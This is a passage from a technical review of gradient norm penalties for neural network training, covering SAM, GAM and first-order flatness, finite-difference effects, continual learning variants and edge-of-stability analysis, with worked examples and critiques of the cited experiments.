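The WideResNet and VGG16 results use cutout, which masks a random square in each training image. VGG16, an older convolutional network, often failed to train at large learning rates without batch normalisation, which rescales the signals between layers. These failures were especially common with SAM. With batch normalisation, the penalty gave the lowest error on both CIFAR datasets.

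SAM alone gives most of the improvement over standard training, and tuning α adds the rest. On CIFAR-10, SAM improved the WideResNet by 0.38 points and the penalty improved it by 0.65, which is the basis of the paper's claim of improvements up to 70% greater than SAM's. The 0.27-point difference is about twice the standard deviation between runs.

The tuning also favoured the penalty. Zhao and colleagues started from SAM's best setting and then tried nine values of α for the penalty, and the paper describes no separate validation set for choosing among them. On ImageNet they tried only two values, so the gains there are less open to this objection.

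The comparison with standard training has a different weakness, because all three methods ran for up to 100 epochs on ImageNet even though SAM and the penalty compute two gradients per step and standard training computes one. In Foret and colleagues' experiments, doubling the length of ordinary ResNet-50 training lowered its error by 0.6 points, close to the penalty's gain of 0.77 points. The comparison between the penalty and SAM avoids this problem because both compute two gradients per step.

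For the WideResNet, the best α was about 0.7 or 0.8 on both CIFAR datasets, whether r was 0.05 or 0.1. The geometric account of SAM does not easily explain this. Chen and Zhou proved that some mixture of g₁ and g₂ approximates the direction of the worst point better than g₂ alone. But on a quadratic, raising α always turns the mixture further towards the sharply curved directions, so the better mixtures have α above 1. The values that worked best for Zhao and colleagues were below 1. If the quadratic is representative, their gain over SAM does not come from locating the worst point more accurately.

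### Does a small gradient norm mean a flat minimum?

Zhao and colleagues justify the penalty with a bound on how fast the loss can change. By the mean value theorem, for any weights w′ near w,

|L(w′) − L(w)| ≤ ‖∇L(z)‖ · ‖w′ − w‖

where z is some point on the line between them. As w′ approaches w, so does z, and the bound on the slope approaches ‖∇L(w)‖. They conclude that reducing the gradient norm at w gives the loss a small local Lipschitz constant, which is an upper limit on its slope, and so leads to a flat minimum.

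The last step does not follow, because letting w′ approach w shrinks the neighbourhood to a single point, and flatness is a property of a region. The gradient norm at a minimum cannot show whether it is flat, since the gradient is zero even at a sharp minimum. Bounding the loss throughout a neighbourhood requires the largest gradient norm in that neighbourhood, which gradient norm aware minimisation (GAM) was later designed to penalise.

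The paper's experiments also show that a small gradient norm does not guarantee a low test error. Zhao and colleagues trained the WideResNet on CIFAR-10 with α between 1.1 and 2. At α = 2, the gradient norm fell almost to zero soon after training began. At smaller values of α, it stayed steady for a while and then collapsed within a few epochs. The test error rose as soon as the collapse began. The runs also ended with different test errors, although all their gradient norms were near zero.

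One possible explanation is that the gradient is zero at hilltops and saddle points as well as at minima. Take a loss with a peak, L(x) = −½λx². Its gradient norm is λ|x|, so the penalised loss is

−½λx² + cλ|x|

This has a local minimum at the top of the hill. Any weight within distance c of the peak moves uphill towards it, and a larger α widens that region because c = αr. A strong penalty could therefore hold a network at a point with small gradients and high loss. Zhao and colleagues did not test this explanation.

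With a negative α, which rewards large gradients, training failed to converge in every trial. The paper presents this as support for the penalty, but the result shows only that rewarding large gradients makes training unstable.

So the Lipschitz argument does not explain why moderate values of α help. As with the implicit penalty, the explanation must be the path that training takes.

### Why the finite step affects the solution

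The finite difference looks like a mere shortcut, which an exact Hessian-vector product should match or beat. Karakida, Takase and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding Gradient Regularization in Deep Learning*, found the opposite. They used the squared penalty (γ/2)‖∇L‖², whose gradient is γHg for g = ∇L(w), and compared three ways to compute Hg:

- the forward difference, [∇L(w + sg) − g]/s, which looks a step uphill;
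- the backward difference, [g − ∇L(w − sg)]/s, which looks a step downhill;
- double backpropagation, which differentiates the gradient computation itself and so gives Hg exactly.

An ordinary gradient takes about three matrix multiplications per layer. Training with the penalty takes about six with a finite difference and nine with double backpropagation. On ResNets, the finite difference was more than twice as fast. It also needs less memory, because double backpropagation must store the intermediate results of the first gradient computation.

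The forward difference gave the highest test accuracy as well, here for a WideResNet-28-10:

| Test accuracy (%) | Forward | Backward | Double backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, no augmentation | 92.4 | 91.9 | 91.7 |
| CIFAR-10, augmentation | 96.1 | 95.9 | 95.9 |
| CIFAR-100, no augmentation | 71.9 | 71.2 | 70.3 |
| CIFAR-100, augmentation | 81.2 | 80.2 | 80.3 |

Each figure is the best average over a grid of settings. The two finite-difference methods had a step size to tune, which gave them more chances of a good result than double backpropagation. But the forward and backward versions had identical grids, so this cannot explain the difference between them.

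The cause must be a change in curvature along the step. A forward difference equals Hg with H averaged over the line from w to w + sg, while a backward difference averages H from w − sg to w. All three methods give the same update if the Hessian is constant, as in linear regression with squared error. They differ if curvature increases away from the minimum, as in L(x) = ¼x⁴. At x = 1 the exact value of Hg is 3, but with s = 0.1 the forward difference gives 3.31 and the backward difference 2.71. The forward difference thus penalises a valley more if its curvature increases uphill. It uses information from the surrounding region that the exact gradient of the pointwise penalty lacks.

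Karakida and colleagues analysed a diagonal linear network to work out which solution each version reaches. The network's prediction is a weighted sum of the inputs, where each coefficient is a difference of two squares, βᵢ = pᵢ² − qᵢ². When there are more coefficients than training examples, infinitely many solutions fit the data. Earlier work had shown that the solution gradient flow reaches depends on the starting size a of the weights. A large a leads to a solution with a small sum of squared coefficients, while a small a leads to one with a small sum of absolute values, which tends to be sparse, with most coefficients near zero.

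Adding the penalty has the same effect as changing the starting size. For small γ, a becomes approximately

a · exp[−γ(A + sB + s²C)]

A and B cannot be negative, and B depends only on the errors at the start of training. With the forward difference, s is positive, so a small step shrinks the effective starting size more than the exact penalty does and leads to a sparser solution. With the backward difference, s is negative, so the term sB works against sparsity.

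Karakida and colleagues checked this on a problem with 100 inputs, 50 training examples and a sparse true answer. As the forward step grew, the solutions became sparser, and test loss and λmax fell. Beyond some step size the effect weakened slightly, and at still larger steps training diverged. With a backward step, the effective initialisation scale grew.

This shows how a finite step can change the final solution, but not that flatness causes better generalisation. The true solution was sparse by design, so sparsity alone would explain the lower test loss, and λmax may have fallen only as a side effect. The solutions that training favours in a full network have no such simple description. The experiments agree with the theory in that ResNet-18 and a four-layer network also did best with a fairly large forward step, around s = 0.1. The best settings were close to γ = s, which gives SAM without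 the division by the gradient norm.

The same difference appears in flooding, a method that reverses the direction of training whenever the training loss falls below a chosen level. Suppose one step goes uphill and the next goes down again. The combined change is

−η[∇L(w + ηg) − g]

This is exactly a step on the forward-difference penalty, with s and γ both equal to the learning rate. Taking the downhill step first gives the backward-difference version. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) uses the forward difference to train language models.

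### Penalising only some layers

The second gradient remains the main source of extra computation in these methods. Lee (2024), in *Layer-wise Adaptive Gradient Norm Penalizing Method for Efficient and Accurate Deep Learning*, reduced this computation by penalising only the few layers with the largest gradient norms at the previous step. These layers are mostly near the output, where backpropagation starts, so backpropagation for the uphill move can stop once it reaches the earliest chosen layer.

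The table compares this with SGD and with Zhao and colleagues' method on all layers. Speeds are in images per second.

| Network and data | SGD | All layers | Selected layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | 91.96% (659) | 92.64% (460) | 92.81% (604) |
| WideResNet-28-10, CIFAR-100 | 79.41% (229) | 80.83% (140) | 81.25% (191) |
| WideResNet-16, Flowers102 | 69.82% (604) | 74.77% (402) | 75.56% (463) |
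| Vision transformer, CIFAR-100 (fine-tuning) | 90.73% (77) | 91.46% (50) | 91.36% (54) |

Lee penalised four layers in the first two cases, two in the third and one in the last. The selective penalty was as accurate as the full one, and training was 8% to 30% slower than with SGD. Where the selective penalty was slightly more accurate, the difference was mostly within the variation between runs.

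The choice of layers affected accuracy. On CIFAR-100, penalising the four layers with the largest gradient norms gave 81.25% accuracy, four random layers gave 80.67%, and the four with the smallest norms gave 80.01%. Even the worst choice slightly outperformed SGD on CIFAR-100, but not on CIFAR-10.

Lee's measurements are further evidence against judging a minimum by its gradient norm. Early in training, both penalties kept the norm of the full gradient lower than it was with SGD. After Lee lowered the learning rate, the norm was higher with the penalties than with SGD, although the penalised networks were more accurate. The norm before this change tracked accuracy better than the norm after it, which again suggests that the penalty works by changing the path of training.

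In federated learning, many clients train a shared model without pooling their data. *DP-FedPGN* (Liu, Tian and colleagues, 2025) penalised an estimate of the shared model's gradient norm and raised CIFAR-10 accuracy under privacy protection from 45.5% to 58.5%. Part of that gain may not come from flatness, because the penalty also made the clients' updates smaller, so they lost less information when the privacy mechanism limited their size.

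## Penalising the largest gradient norm in a neighbourhood (2023–2026)

Instead of the gradient norm at the current weights, Zhang and colleagues penalise the largest gradient norm anywhere within a distance ρ of them. They call the resulting measure first-order flatness:

R1(w) = ρ · max ‖∇L(w + ε)‖ over all ε with ‖ε‖ ≤ ρ

Despite the name, a larger R1 means a sharper region. Multiplying the slope by ρ gives a change in loss, so R1 can be compared with the worst-case loss increase R0.

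A loss with one weight, L(x) = ½λx², shows how this differs from the pointwise penalty. The steepest point in the neighbourhood is the edge furthest from the minimum, where the slope is λ(|x| + ρ). Therefore

R1 = ρλ|x| + ρ²λ

The term ρλ|x| is ρ times the pointwise gradient norm, and it vanishes at the minimum. The term ρ²λ remains, so R1 is larger at a sharp minimum than at a flat one.

### R1 and the worst-case loss increase

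R0 never exceeds R1. To prove this, let ε\* be the move within the ball that raises the loss most. The mean value bound that Zhao and colleagues used gives R0 ≤ ‖∇L(z)‖ · ‖ε\*‖ for some point z on the line from w to w + ε\*. That gradient norm is no larger than the largest one in the ball, and ε\* is no longer than ρ, so the product is at most R1.

A low R1 therefore guarantees a low R0, but not the reverse, which is why Zhang and colleagues call R1 the stronger measure. At quadratic minima, R0 is ½λmaxρ² and R1 is λmaxρ², so the two measures rank these minima identically. R1 can have an advantage as a measure of minima only where the loss is not quadratic within the ball, and Zhang and colleagues describe two such cases.

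In one case, the ball contains several minima, which they found to be common in trained networks. For example, L(x) = A(1 − cos kx) is a row of equal valleys, and doubling k packs them twice as tightly. At the bottom of a valley, as long as the ball reaches a peak, R0 stays at 2A because it depends only on the highest point in the ball, while R1 = ρAk doubles.

In the other case, the ball is too small for R0 to reflect how the loss grows outside it. With ρ = 1, R0 is 1 for the loss x² and 0.9 for 0.9x⁴, so the quartic is flatter by this measure. But R1 is 2 for the quadratic and 3.6 for the quartic, which reverses the ranking. At x = 1.5, outside the ball, the quadratic loss is 2.25 and the quartic loss is about 4.6, consistent with the quartic's larger gradient at the ball's edge.

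Conversely, a loss that rises steeply over a short distance and then levels off has a high R1, even though the loss stays low further out. Neither case involves test data, so the two cases show that R1 and R0 can disagree, but not that R1 predicts test error better. Zhang and colleagues list this as an open question.

### The GAM algorithm

Gradient norm aware minimisation (GAM) trains on L(w) + cR1(w), where c sets the strength of the penalty. Finding the exact maximum in R1 would take too long, so each training step approximates it on a mini-batch:

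1. Compute the loss gradient g at the current weights w.
2. Compute the ascent direction f = ∇‖∇L(w)‖ = Hg/‖g‖, in which the gradient norm grows fastest. This takes one Hessian-vector product.
3. Move to w′ = w + ρf/‖f‖.
4. Compute h = ρH′g′/‖g′‖, where g′ and H′ are the gradient and Hessian at w′. This takes a second Hessian-vector product.
5. Return to w and update it: w ← w − η(g + ch).

The algorithm makes two approximations. First, it treats the gradient norm as linear within the ball, so it makes one move along f instead of searching for the maximum. Second, it drops the term in the full derivative that accounts for how this move changes with w, which involves third derivatives of the loss. SAM drops the corresponding term in its own derivative. If the move reached the exact maximum, the dropped term would be zero, because small changes of direction there leave the gradient norm unchanged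 to first order. Dropping it therefore causes error only to the extent that step 3 misses the maximum.

The approximation also brings back the old problem at an exact minimum. When g = 0, the Hessian-vector product in step 2 is zero, and the small constant GAM adds to each denominator prevents division by zero. The weights therefore do not move in step 3, and h is zero however sharp the minimum is. This seldom happens in training, because a mini-batch gradient is rarely exactly zero.

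### A worked example

For the loss ½(10x² + y²), the gradient at (0.01, 0.1) is (0.1, 0.1), so SAM moves in the direction (0.71, 0.71). GAM first multiplies the gradient by the Hessian, which stretches it tenfold along x, so it moves in the direction (0.995, 0.10).

SAM arrives at about (0.081, 0.171), where the gradient norm is 0.82. GAM arrives at about (0.110, 0.110), where the norm is 1.101. The largest gradient norm within the ball is 1.105, so one step of GAM nearly reaches it.

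The resulting updates differ too. With c = 1, GAM adds about (0.995, 0.010) to the loss gradient, a correction 100 times as large along x as along y. A pointwise penalty of the same strength adds (0.707, 0.071), which is ten times as large along x as along y. GAM multiplies by the Hessian once more than the pointwise penalty does, and repeated multiplication by the Hessian is a standard way to find the direction of largest curvature.

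GAM's point also has a higher loss than SAM's, 0.066 against 0.047, so in this example GAM comes closer than SAM to the highest loss in the ball, which is what SAM is meant to find. GAM's loss is in fact close to that maximum. A better search alone probably would not reduce test error much, though, since Foret and colleagues found that extra uphill steps in SAM hardly changed it.

### Test accuracy

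Zhang and colleagues compared GAM with ordinary training, SAM, and the pointwise penalty of Zhao and colleagues. They also combined GAM with SAM by replacing g in the update with SAM's gradient. The CIFAR-100 results below use basic image augmentation.

| Test accuracy (%) | Standard | Pointwise penalty | SAM | GAM | GAM with SAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | 78.32 | 78.80 | 79.27 | 79.53 | 80.45 |
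| ResNet-101, CIFAR-100 | 80.47 | 81.17 | 82.03 | 82.21 | 83.13 |
| WideResNet-28-10, CIFAR-100 | 81.40 | 82.30 | 83.41 | 83.45 | 84.31 |
| PyramidNet-110, CIFAR-100 | 82.74 | 83.99 | 85.01 | 84.91 | 85.25 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 76.01 | – | 76.47 | 76.59 | 76.86 |
| ResNet-101, ImageNet | 77.69 | – | 78.35 | 78.45 | 78.70 |
| Vision transformer (ViT-B/32), ImageNet | 71.15 | – | 73.10 | 73.58 | 73.70 |
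| ResNet-32, CIFAR-10 with 80% label noise | 63.16 | – | 70.65 | 73.82 | 76.33 |

GAM clearly outperforms standard training, but on correctly labelled data its lead over SAM is mostly within a few tenths of a percentage point. Stronger augmentation widened the lead in some cases. With cutout, for example, the WideResNet reached 83.69% accuracy on CIFAR-100 with GAM and 82.38% with SAM. But on CIFAR-10, the same network did worse with GAM than with SAM under all four kinds of augmentation, and under one of them GAM also did worse than SGD.

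The advantage over SAM is largest with label noise, at 3.2 points when 80% of the labels are noisy. These figures use the best accuracy each method reached during training, not its final accuracy. This gives every method the benefit of stopping before it memorises the wrong labels, so slower memorisation alone is unlikely to explain the whole gain.

The comparison with the pointwise penalty is less reliable. Zhao and colleagues' method includes SAM as a special case and usually beat it in their experiments. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, it scores 0.5 to 1.1 points below SAM on CIFAR-100, which suggests poor tuning, although they followed the original paper's search procedure. For the WideResNet with cutout, Zhao and colleagues reported 85.7% accuracy with their penalty, while Zhang and colleagues obtained 82.5% with the same penalty and 83.7% with their own method, GAM. Differences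 in the training set-up may explain part of the gap.

An experiment with ResNet-101 on CIFAR-100 gives better evidence that measuring the gradient norm away from the current weights helps, because it avoids the problem of a weak baseline. Zhang and colleagues removed the uphill move from GAM, leaving a penalty on the gradient norm at the current weights. Accuracy was lower than with any of the positive radii they tried.

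### Computation and tuning

The two Hessian-vector products make GAM slow. On CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 processed 2,593 images per second with SGD, 1,314 with SAM and 658 with GAM. But GAM is faster than SAM, and about as accurate, when it runs on only a tenth of the steps. When Zhang and colleagues did this with a larger c, training ran at 77% of SGD's speed and reached 96.15% accuracy, against 96.17% with GAM at every step. On CIFAR-100, the same change lowered accuracy from 79.53% to 79.42%.

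They also describe an accelerated version that replaces both Hessian-vector products with finite differences, using four gradient evaluations in total. The finite difference that sets the ascent direction is also SAM's correction to the loss gradient, so the accelerated version adds that correction without further gradient evaluations. It therefore penalises both R0 and R1. Because the subtracted gradients could disturb training, it removes their component parallel to the added gradients. The resulting update no longer directly approximates the gradient of L + cR1. Karakida and colleagues' results on finite differences are another reason not to assume that the two versions find the same solutions.

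The main comparisons match the number of epochs but not computation. Applying GAM at every step took about four times as much computing time as SGD and twice as much as SAM, and the paper reports no SGD runs that were four times as long. Its results therefore do not show that GAM is the best use of a fixed amount of computation.

Tuning was more balanced, though not equal. Zhang and colleagues chose the learning rate and weight decay (a penalty on large weights) for the standard optimiser and kept them for SAM and GAM, which favours the standard optimiser. They tried six values of ρ for both SAM and GAM, but also 13 values of c for GAM, so GAM had 78 combinations and SAM had six. They chose among these using a validation set taken from the training data, not the test set, which limits the advantage GAM gains from its larger search. Some reported settings, such as ρ = 0.04 for CIFAR-10, are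 not in the listed grid, so the search was not exactly as described.

### What the convergence theorem covers

Zhang and colleagues prove that GAM converges if both the learning rate and the radius shrink in proportion to 1/√t, where t is the step number. The squared gradient norm of the penalised loss, averaged over T steps, is then at most

(C₁ + C₂ log T)/√T

for constants C₁ and C₂. This goes to zero as training continues, so the weights approach points where the penalised loss is stationary.

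The proof bounds the gradients of the loss and the penalty separately. If the curvature never exceeds K, the penalty's gradient at step t has length at most cKρ₀/√t, where ρ₀ is the starting radius. This bound goes to zero as t grows, wherever the weights are, including at a sharp minimum.

By step 10,000 the radius is a hundredth of its starting value. At a quadratic minimum, R1 is proportional to ρ², so it has shrunk to a ten-thousandth of its starting value. The theorem thus shows that a vanishing penalty does not prevent training from reaching a stationary point, but it does not determine which one. With a fixed radius, the same argument would bound the penalty's gradient only by a constant.

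### R1 in continual learning

In continual learning, a network learns a series of tasks with little or no access to the data from earlier ones. Training on a new task often ruins performance on the old ones, which is called catastrophic forgetting. Flatness has an additional rationale here because later training moves the weights. The same move should increase the old tasks' loss less if that loss is flat around the weights learned for them.

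C-Flat, an optimiser for continual learning, minimises L + R0 + cR1 by adding GAM's penalty gradient to SAM's gradient. In *C-Flat++*, Li, Yuan and colleagues (2025) combined it with seven continual learning methods and tested each in eight settings. C-Flat gave higher average accuracy than SGD in 52 of the 56 cases. The mean gain over the seven methods ranged from 0.7 to 1.9 points across settings.

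It is less clear that these gains come from remembering old tasks. With WA, a method that rebalances a network's outputs between old and new classes, C-Flat raised accuracy on the newest task from 56.6% to 69.4%, while accuracy on old tasks went from 51.5% to 51.3%. With MEMO, which adds new layers for each task, both figures rose. In four of seven cases, accuracy on earlier tasks fell further with C-Flat than with the baseline. Li and colleagues attribute this to C-Flat's higher starting accuracy, which leaves more room for a fall.

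They also varied when C-Flat replaced SGD:

| Steps that use C-Flat | Average accuracy | Images per second |
|---|---|---|
| None | 69.13% | 2,717 |
| First quarter | 69.43% | 1,776 |
| Last quarter | 69.91% | 1,776 |
| A quarter, chosen by gradient norm (C-Flat++) | 70.39% | 1,766 |
| All | 70.79% | 939 |

C-Flat++ applies the penalty when the squared mini-batch gradient norm exceeds a threshold that adjusts during training. In this test, the penalty helped more late in training than early, and choosing steps by gradient norm worked better than using either fixed period. These results do not separate the effect of R1 from that of R0, because C-Flat switches both on together.

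Li, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *A Faster Path to Continual Learning*, found that the R1 correction changes SAM's gradient less than SAM changes the ordinary gradient. They split this correction into a part parallel to the gradient at GAM's uphill point and a part perpendicular to it. The perpendicular part changed slowly between steps, so their method, C-Flat Turbo, stores and reuses it for several steps. It also skips the R1 calculation unless the gradient norm at the uphill point is unusually large. C-Flat ran at about 26% to 34% of the standard optimiser's speed, and Turbo at 59% to 68%, with equal or slightly higher accuracy in most cases.

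Much of the R1 calculation can be skipped, which may mean that the correction is easy to approximate or that it contributes little. Comparisons with methods that use only R0 suggest that it contributes little. AE-SAM, which applies SAM only at selected steps, reached 89.70% average accuracy with the continual learning method L2P, against 89.78% for Turbo, and 92.03% with another method, EASE, against 92.36%. AE-SAM was also faster in both cases. However, these networks started from pre-trained weights, which left little room for improvement. EASE already scored 91.91% with the standard optimiser.

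*Beyond Sharpness* (Chen, Gong and colleagues, 2026) gives a wider comparison, covering six continual learning methods in four settings each. In accuracy averaged over the whole series of tasks, GAM alone did worse than SAM in 18 of the 24 cases, and C-Flat, which uses both penalties, beat SAM in only ten. This conflicts with the 2025 C-Flat++ paper, where C-Flat outperformed SAM with every method tested. The differences are often small, and on CIFAR-10 the standard deviations reach seven points. One of the largest gaps was for FOSTER, another network-expansion method, on CIFAR-10, where accuracy was 65.2% with SGD, 74.8% with SAM, 63.9% with GAM and 73.7% with C-Flat. Only SAM and C-Flat, which both penalise R0, improved on SGD in that case.

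Chen and colleagues also tested which part of GAM's ascent direction is useful. On a mini-batch, that direction combines a part shared with the full training set and one specific to the batch. They estimated the shared part with a running average over earlier batches and subtracted a fixed multiple of it to isolate the batch-specific part. In ordinary image classification with ResNets on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, moving uphill along the batch-specific part gave higher accuracy than standard GAM, while using the shared part lowered accuracy. Random directions also did worse than the batch-specific part.

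Their optimiser, FLAD, uses the batch-specific directions for both R0 and R1. It had the highest average accuracy in all 24 continual learning cases, but its advantage over SAM was often below one point, and it had an extra setting to tune.

This agrees with the results on pointwise penalties, where Novack and colleagues recovered most of the benefit of small batches only when they computed the gradient norm on small micro-batches. It also creates a difficulty for the theory behind GAM. Zhang and colleagues define R1 from the full training loss, so the shared part of the ascent direction should lead towards the largest gradient norm in their definition. If the batch-specific part gives better results, searching for that maximum more accurately may not improve test accuracy.

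## How gradient norm penalties act on the largest Hessian eigenvalue (2021–2026)

Zhang and colleagues had another reason for penalising R1, the radius ρ times the largest gradient norm within that radius. At some minima, R1 is proportional to the largest Hessian eigenvalue, λmax, which is hard to lower directly. Their proof is correct but assumes a quadratic loss, and their experiment suggests that the loss around a trained network is not quadratic at the radius they used.

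### The eigenvalue lemma

Let w\* be a minimum, and suppose the loss is exactly quadratic within a distance ρ of it. After a move ε, the gradient is Hε, where H is the Hessian at w\*. If εᵢ is the part of the move along the i-th eigenvector, then

‖Hε‖² = Σ λᵢ²εᵢ² ≤ λmax² Σ εᵢ² = λmax²‖ε‖²

The inequality holds because a minimum has no negative eigenvalues, so λmax is also the largest in absolute value. A move of length ρ along the top eigenvector makes the two sides equal. The largest gradient norm in the ball is therefore ρλmax. Multiplying by ρ gives R1 = ρ²λmax, so

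λmax = R1/ρ²

For the loss ½(10x² + y²) and ρ = 0.1, the gradient norm within the ball of radius ρ around the minimum is largest at (±0.1, 0), where it equals 1. So R1 = 0.1 × 1 = 0.1, and R1/ρ² = 10, which is the largest Hessian eigenvalue.

The worst-case loss increase R0 is 0.05 here, so 2R0/ρ² is also 10. Since R1 = 2R0 at every minimum the lemma covers, the lemma gives no reason to prefer R1 to R0, which SAM already approximates.

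### When the curvature varies

A version with an error term covers more realistic losses. Suppose the Hessian changes at a rate of at most M, so that between two points a distance d apart, no curvature changes by more than Md. Adding up the Hessian along the line from w\* to w\* + ε gives the gradient at the far end:

∇L(w\* + ε) = Hε + r, where ‖r‖ ≤ ∫₀¹ Mt‖ε‖² dt = ½M‖ε‖²

The largest gradient norm in the ball then differs from ρλmax by at most ½Mρ², and so

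|R1/ρ² − λmax| ≤ Mρ/2

Two examples show that the error can be this large. The losses 5x² + (100/6)|x|³ and 5x² − (100/6)|x|³ both have curvature 10 at zero and M = 100. With ρ = 0.1, R1/ρ² is 15 for the first and 5 for the second, so it differs from the curvature by 5 in both cases.

Away from a minimum, only half of the result survives. Take the top eigenvector v at any point w, and compare the gradients at w + ρv and w − ρv. They differ by a vector of length at least 2ρλmax − Mρ², so one of them has a norm of at least ρλmax − ½Mρ². This gives an upper bound at every point:

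λmax ≤ R1/ρ² + Mρ/2

But R1/ρ² can be much larger than λmax, because R1 also depends on the slope at w. The straight line L(x) = x has no curvature, yet R1/ρ² is 10 when ρ = 0.1. So R1 can fall during training because the slope falls, while the curvature stays the same.

### How many minima lie within the radius?

Zhang and colleagues tested whether the ball contains more than one minimum. They trained three ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-100 with SAM and chose 100 random directions for each. They moved the weights along each direction in ten steps of 0.01, up to ρ = 0.1, and computed the training loss after each step. Most directions had more than one local minimum.

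A quadratic bowl has only one minimum along any line, so the lemma fails in the case the paper calls common. The bowl is also one of the cases where R1 can improve on R0, so the paper's two arguments for R1 apply to different losses.

The earlier example of a row of equal valleys, A(1 − cos kx), shows how far R1/ρ² can then be from λmax. With A = 0.01, k = 100 and ρ = 0.1, the ball around the central minimum contains three minima. The curvature at each is Ak² = 100, but R1/ρ² is only 10. Doubling k quadruples the curvature but only doubles R1.

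The experiment does not show how large the error is in real networks. ResNet-18 has about 11 million weights, so a random direction is almost perpendicular to the top eigenvector, and the curvature along it reveals little about λmax. The loss should also hardly change along such a direction. If the loss were quadratic with a Hessian trace of 10,000, a random move of length 0.1 would raise it by only about 0.000004 on average. Rounding errors, or evaluating the loss on different mini-batches, could produce extra minima when changes in the loss are this small. Comparing R1/ρ² with λmax in the same trained network would be a more direct test.

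### Measured curvature with GAM

Zhang and colleagues also measured the Hessian's eigenvalues, which shows the effect of GAM without relying on the lemma. They trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100 for 200 epochs. At epochs 100 and 200, they estimated the top eigenvalues by power iteration, which repeatedly multiplies a vector by the Hessian, and the trace by Hutchinson's method, which averages zᵀHz over random vectors z.

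GAM gave a lower λmax and trace than either SGD or SAM. Combining GAM with SAM gave the lowest values at the end of training. With SGD alone, both measures were higher at epoch 200 than at epoch 100.

This is direct evidence that GAM lowers curvature, although it comes from one type of network on one dataset. It does not show that the lemma explains the effect, because the lemma concerns only the top eigenvalue and so does not predict the lower trace. GAM's updates also change the training path in ways that R1 at the final weights does not describe.

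### How a penalty that is zero at every minimum can exclude sharp ones

In Barrett and Dherin's example, a pointwise penalty favours flat minima by pushing the weights sideways along a valley as they descend. Such a penalty can also favour flat minima through its effect on stability. It is zero at a minimum, but it rises faster around a sharp minimum than around a flat one.

Take the squared penalty (γ/2)‖∇L‖². At a displacement ε from a quadratic minimum, the penalised loss is

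L(w\*) + ½εᵀHε + (γ/2)εᵀH²ε

Its Hessian is H + γH², so a direction with curvature λ now has curvature λ + γλ². Each step of gradient descent multiplies the displacement in that direction by 1 − η(λ + γλ²). The displacement stays bounded only if

λ + γλ² ≤ 2/η

Solving for λ gives the largest curvature that a stable minimum can have:

λ ≤ [√(1 + 8γ/η) − 1]/(2γ)

With η = 0.1 and γ = 0.05, the penalty lowers the stability limit on λmax from 20 to about 12.4. Near a minimum with λmax = 15, each step without the penalty multiplies the displacement along the top eigenvector by −0.5, so gradient descent converges. With the penalty, the factor is about −1.6, and the weights move away from the minimum. The minimum of ½(10x² + y²) remains stable, because 10 + 0.05 × 10² = 15 is below 20.

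The limits depend strongly on the learning rate. For γ = 0.05 they are:

| Learning rate η | Largest stable λmax, no penalty | Largest stable λmax, with penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 20 | 12.4 |
| 0.01 | 200 | 54 |
| 0.001 | 2,000 | 190 |

As the learning rate shrinks, the penalty lowers the limit on the largest Hessian eigenvalue by a larger factor, but the limit still rises. With infinitely small steps there is no limit, so only finite steps can make a sharp minimum unstable. This agrees with Barrett and Dherin's proof that the penalty leaves every local minimum of a non-negative loss in place.

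### Training at the edge of stability

Lowering the limit on curvature has an effect only if training would otherwise exceed the new limit. Cohen, Kaur and colleagues (2021) found in *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability* that full-batch training typically reaches the limit. In their experiments, λmax rose during training until it reached 2/η, which is 200 for a learning rate of 0.01. Training on a quadratic loss would diverge above this value, but their networks continued to make progress over time while λmax stayed near it. When they lowered the learning rate, λmax immediately started rising again and stopped at the new, higher limit.

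Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2022) report in *Understanding Edge-of-Stability Training Dynamics with a Minimalist Example* that in such runs the largest eigenvalue, λmax, is often above 2/η during training and the loss oscillates, but the weights converge to a point where λmax is just below 2/η. They built a simple function with the same behaviour and proved why its end points lie so close to this limit.

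A valley whose width changes along its length shows how instability can lower curvature:

L(x, z) = ½F(z)x²

Every point with x = 0 is a minimum, and F(z) is its curvature across the valley. A gradient descent step changes z by −(η/2)F′(z)x², which moves it towards smaller F. If F is above 2/η, the weights oscillate across the valley in growing steps, so x² grows and z moves faster. Once F falls below 2/η, the oscillations die down and z stops, leaving the weights where the curvature is just below 2/η.

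The same account may explain why λmax rose late in training in Zhang and colleagues' SGD run. They lowered the learning rate η along a cosine curve, so the limit 2/η rose towards the end.

### A lower edge for SAM

Agarwala and Dauphin (2023), in *SAM operates far from home*, showed that SAM moves the edge of stability to a lower curvature. They studied a version of SAM that does not divide the uphill step by the gradient norm:

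w ← w − η∇L(w + ρ∇L(w))

Near a quadratic minimum, the gradient at the uphill point is (H + ρH²)ε. This is the gradient of the loss plus the squared penalty with γ = ρ, so the stability limit is the same.

They proved a version of this result for smooth models with squared error, near weights that fit the data exactly. If every eigenvalue is safely below the limit, training from any nearby point converges. If one is above it, some starting points arbitrarily close to the minimum lead the weights away from it. The proof uses the eigenvalues of JJᵀ, where J is the Jacobian of the network's outputs. At an exact fit, these are the non-zero eigenvalues of the Hessian.

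Agarwala and Dauphin tested the formula by training a fully connected network on two CIFAR-10 classes, using the full batch and a learning rate of 0.004. The limit is 500 for gradient descent and about 179 for SAM with ρ = 0.01. In both cases the largest eigenvalue of JJᵀ settled near its limit.

They then trained a WideResNet-28-10 on all of CIFAR-10 with mini-batches, again with squared error. The largest Hessian eigenvalue rose during training with every method, but it rose less when ρ was larger. For the larger values of ρ, η(λmax + ρλmax²) stayed close to 2 and was often slightly above it. Results with cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification, were similar but more variable.

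Agarwala and Dauphin ran a stronger test by switching SAM on or off during training. One run used SAM for the first 50 epochs and SGD afterwards, and another reversed the order. After the switch, λmax moved quickly from one limit to the other, so the current update rule had more influence on λmax than the region that training had reached earlier.

Both schedules improved test error over SGD alone, although using SAM late or throughout generally worked better than using it early. λmax rose soon after SAM stopped, so a low final λmax cannot explain the benefit of early SAM.

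SAM had little effect on the largest eigenvalue at small learning rates. In a simplified model whose outputs are quadratic in the weights, SAM with ρ = 0.04 strongly lowered the eigenvalue at a learning rate of 0.08 but not at 0.003, where some runs ended with a higher eigenvalue than without SAM.

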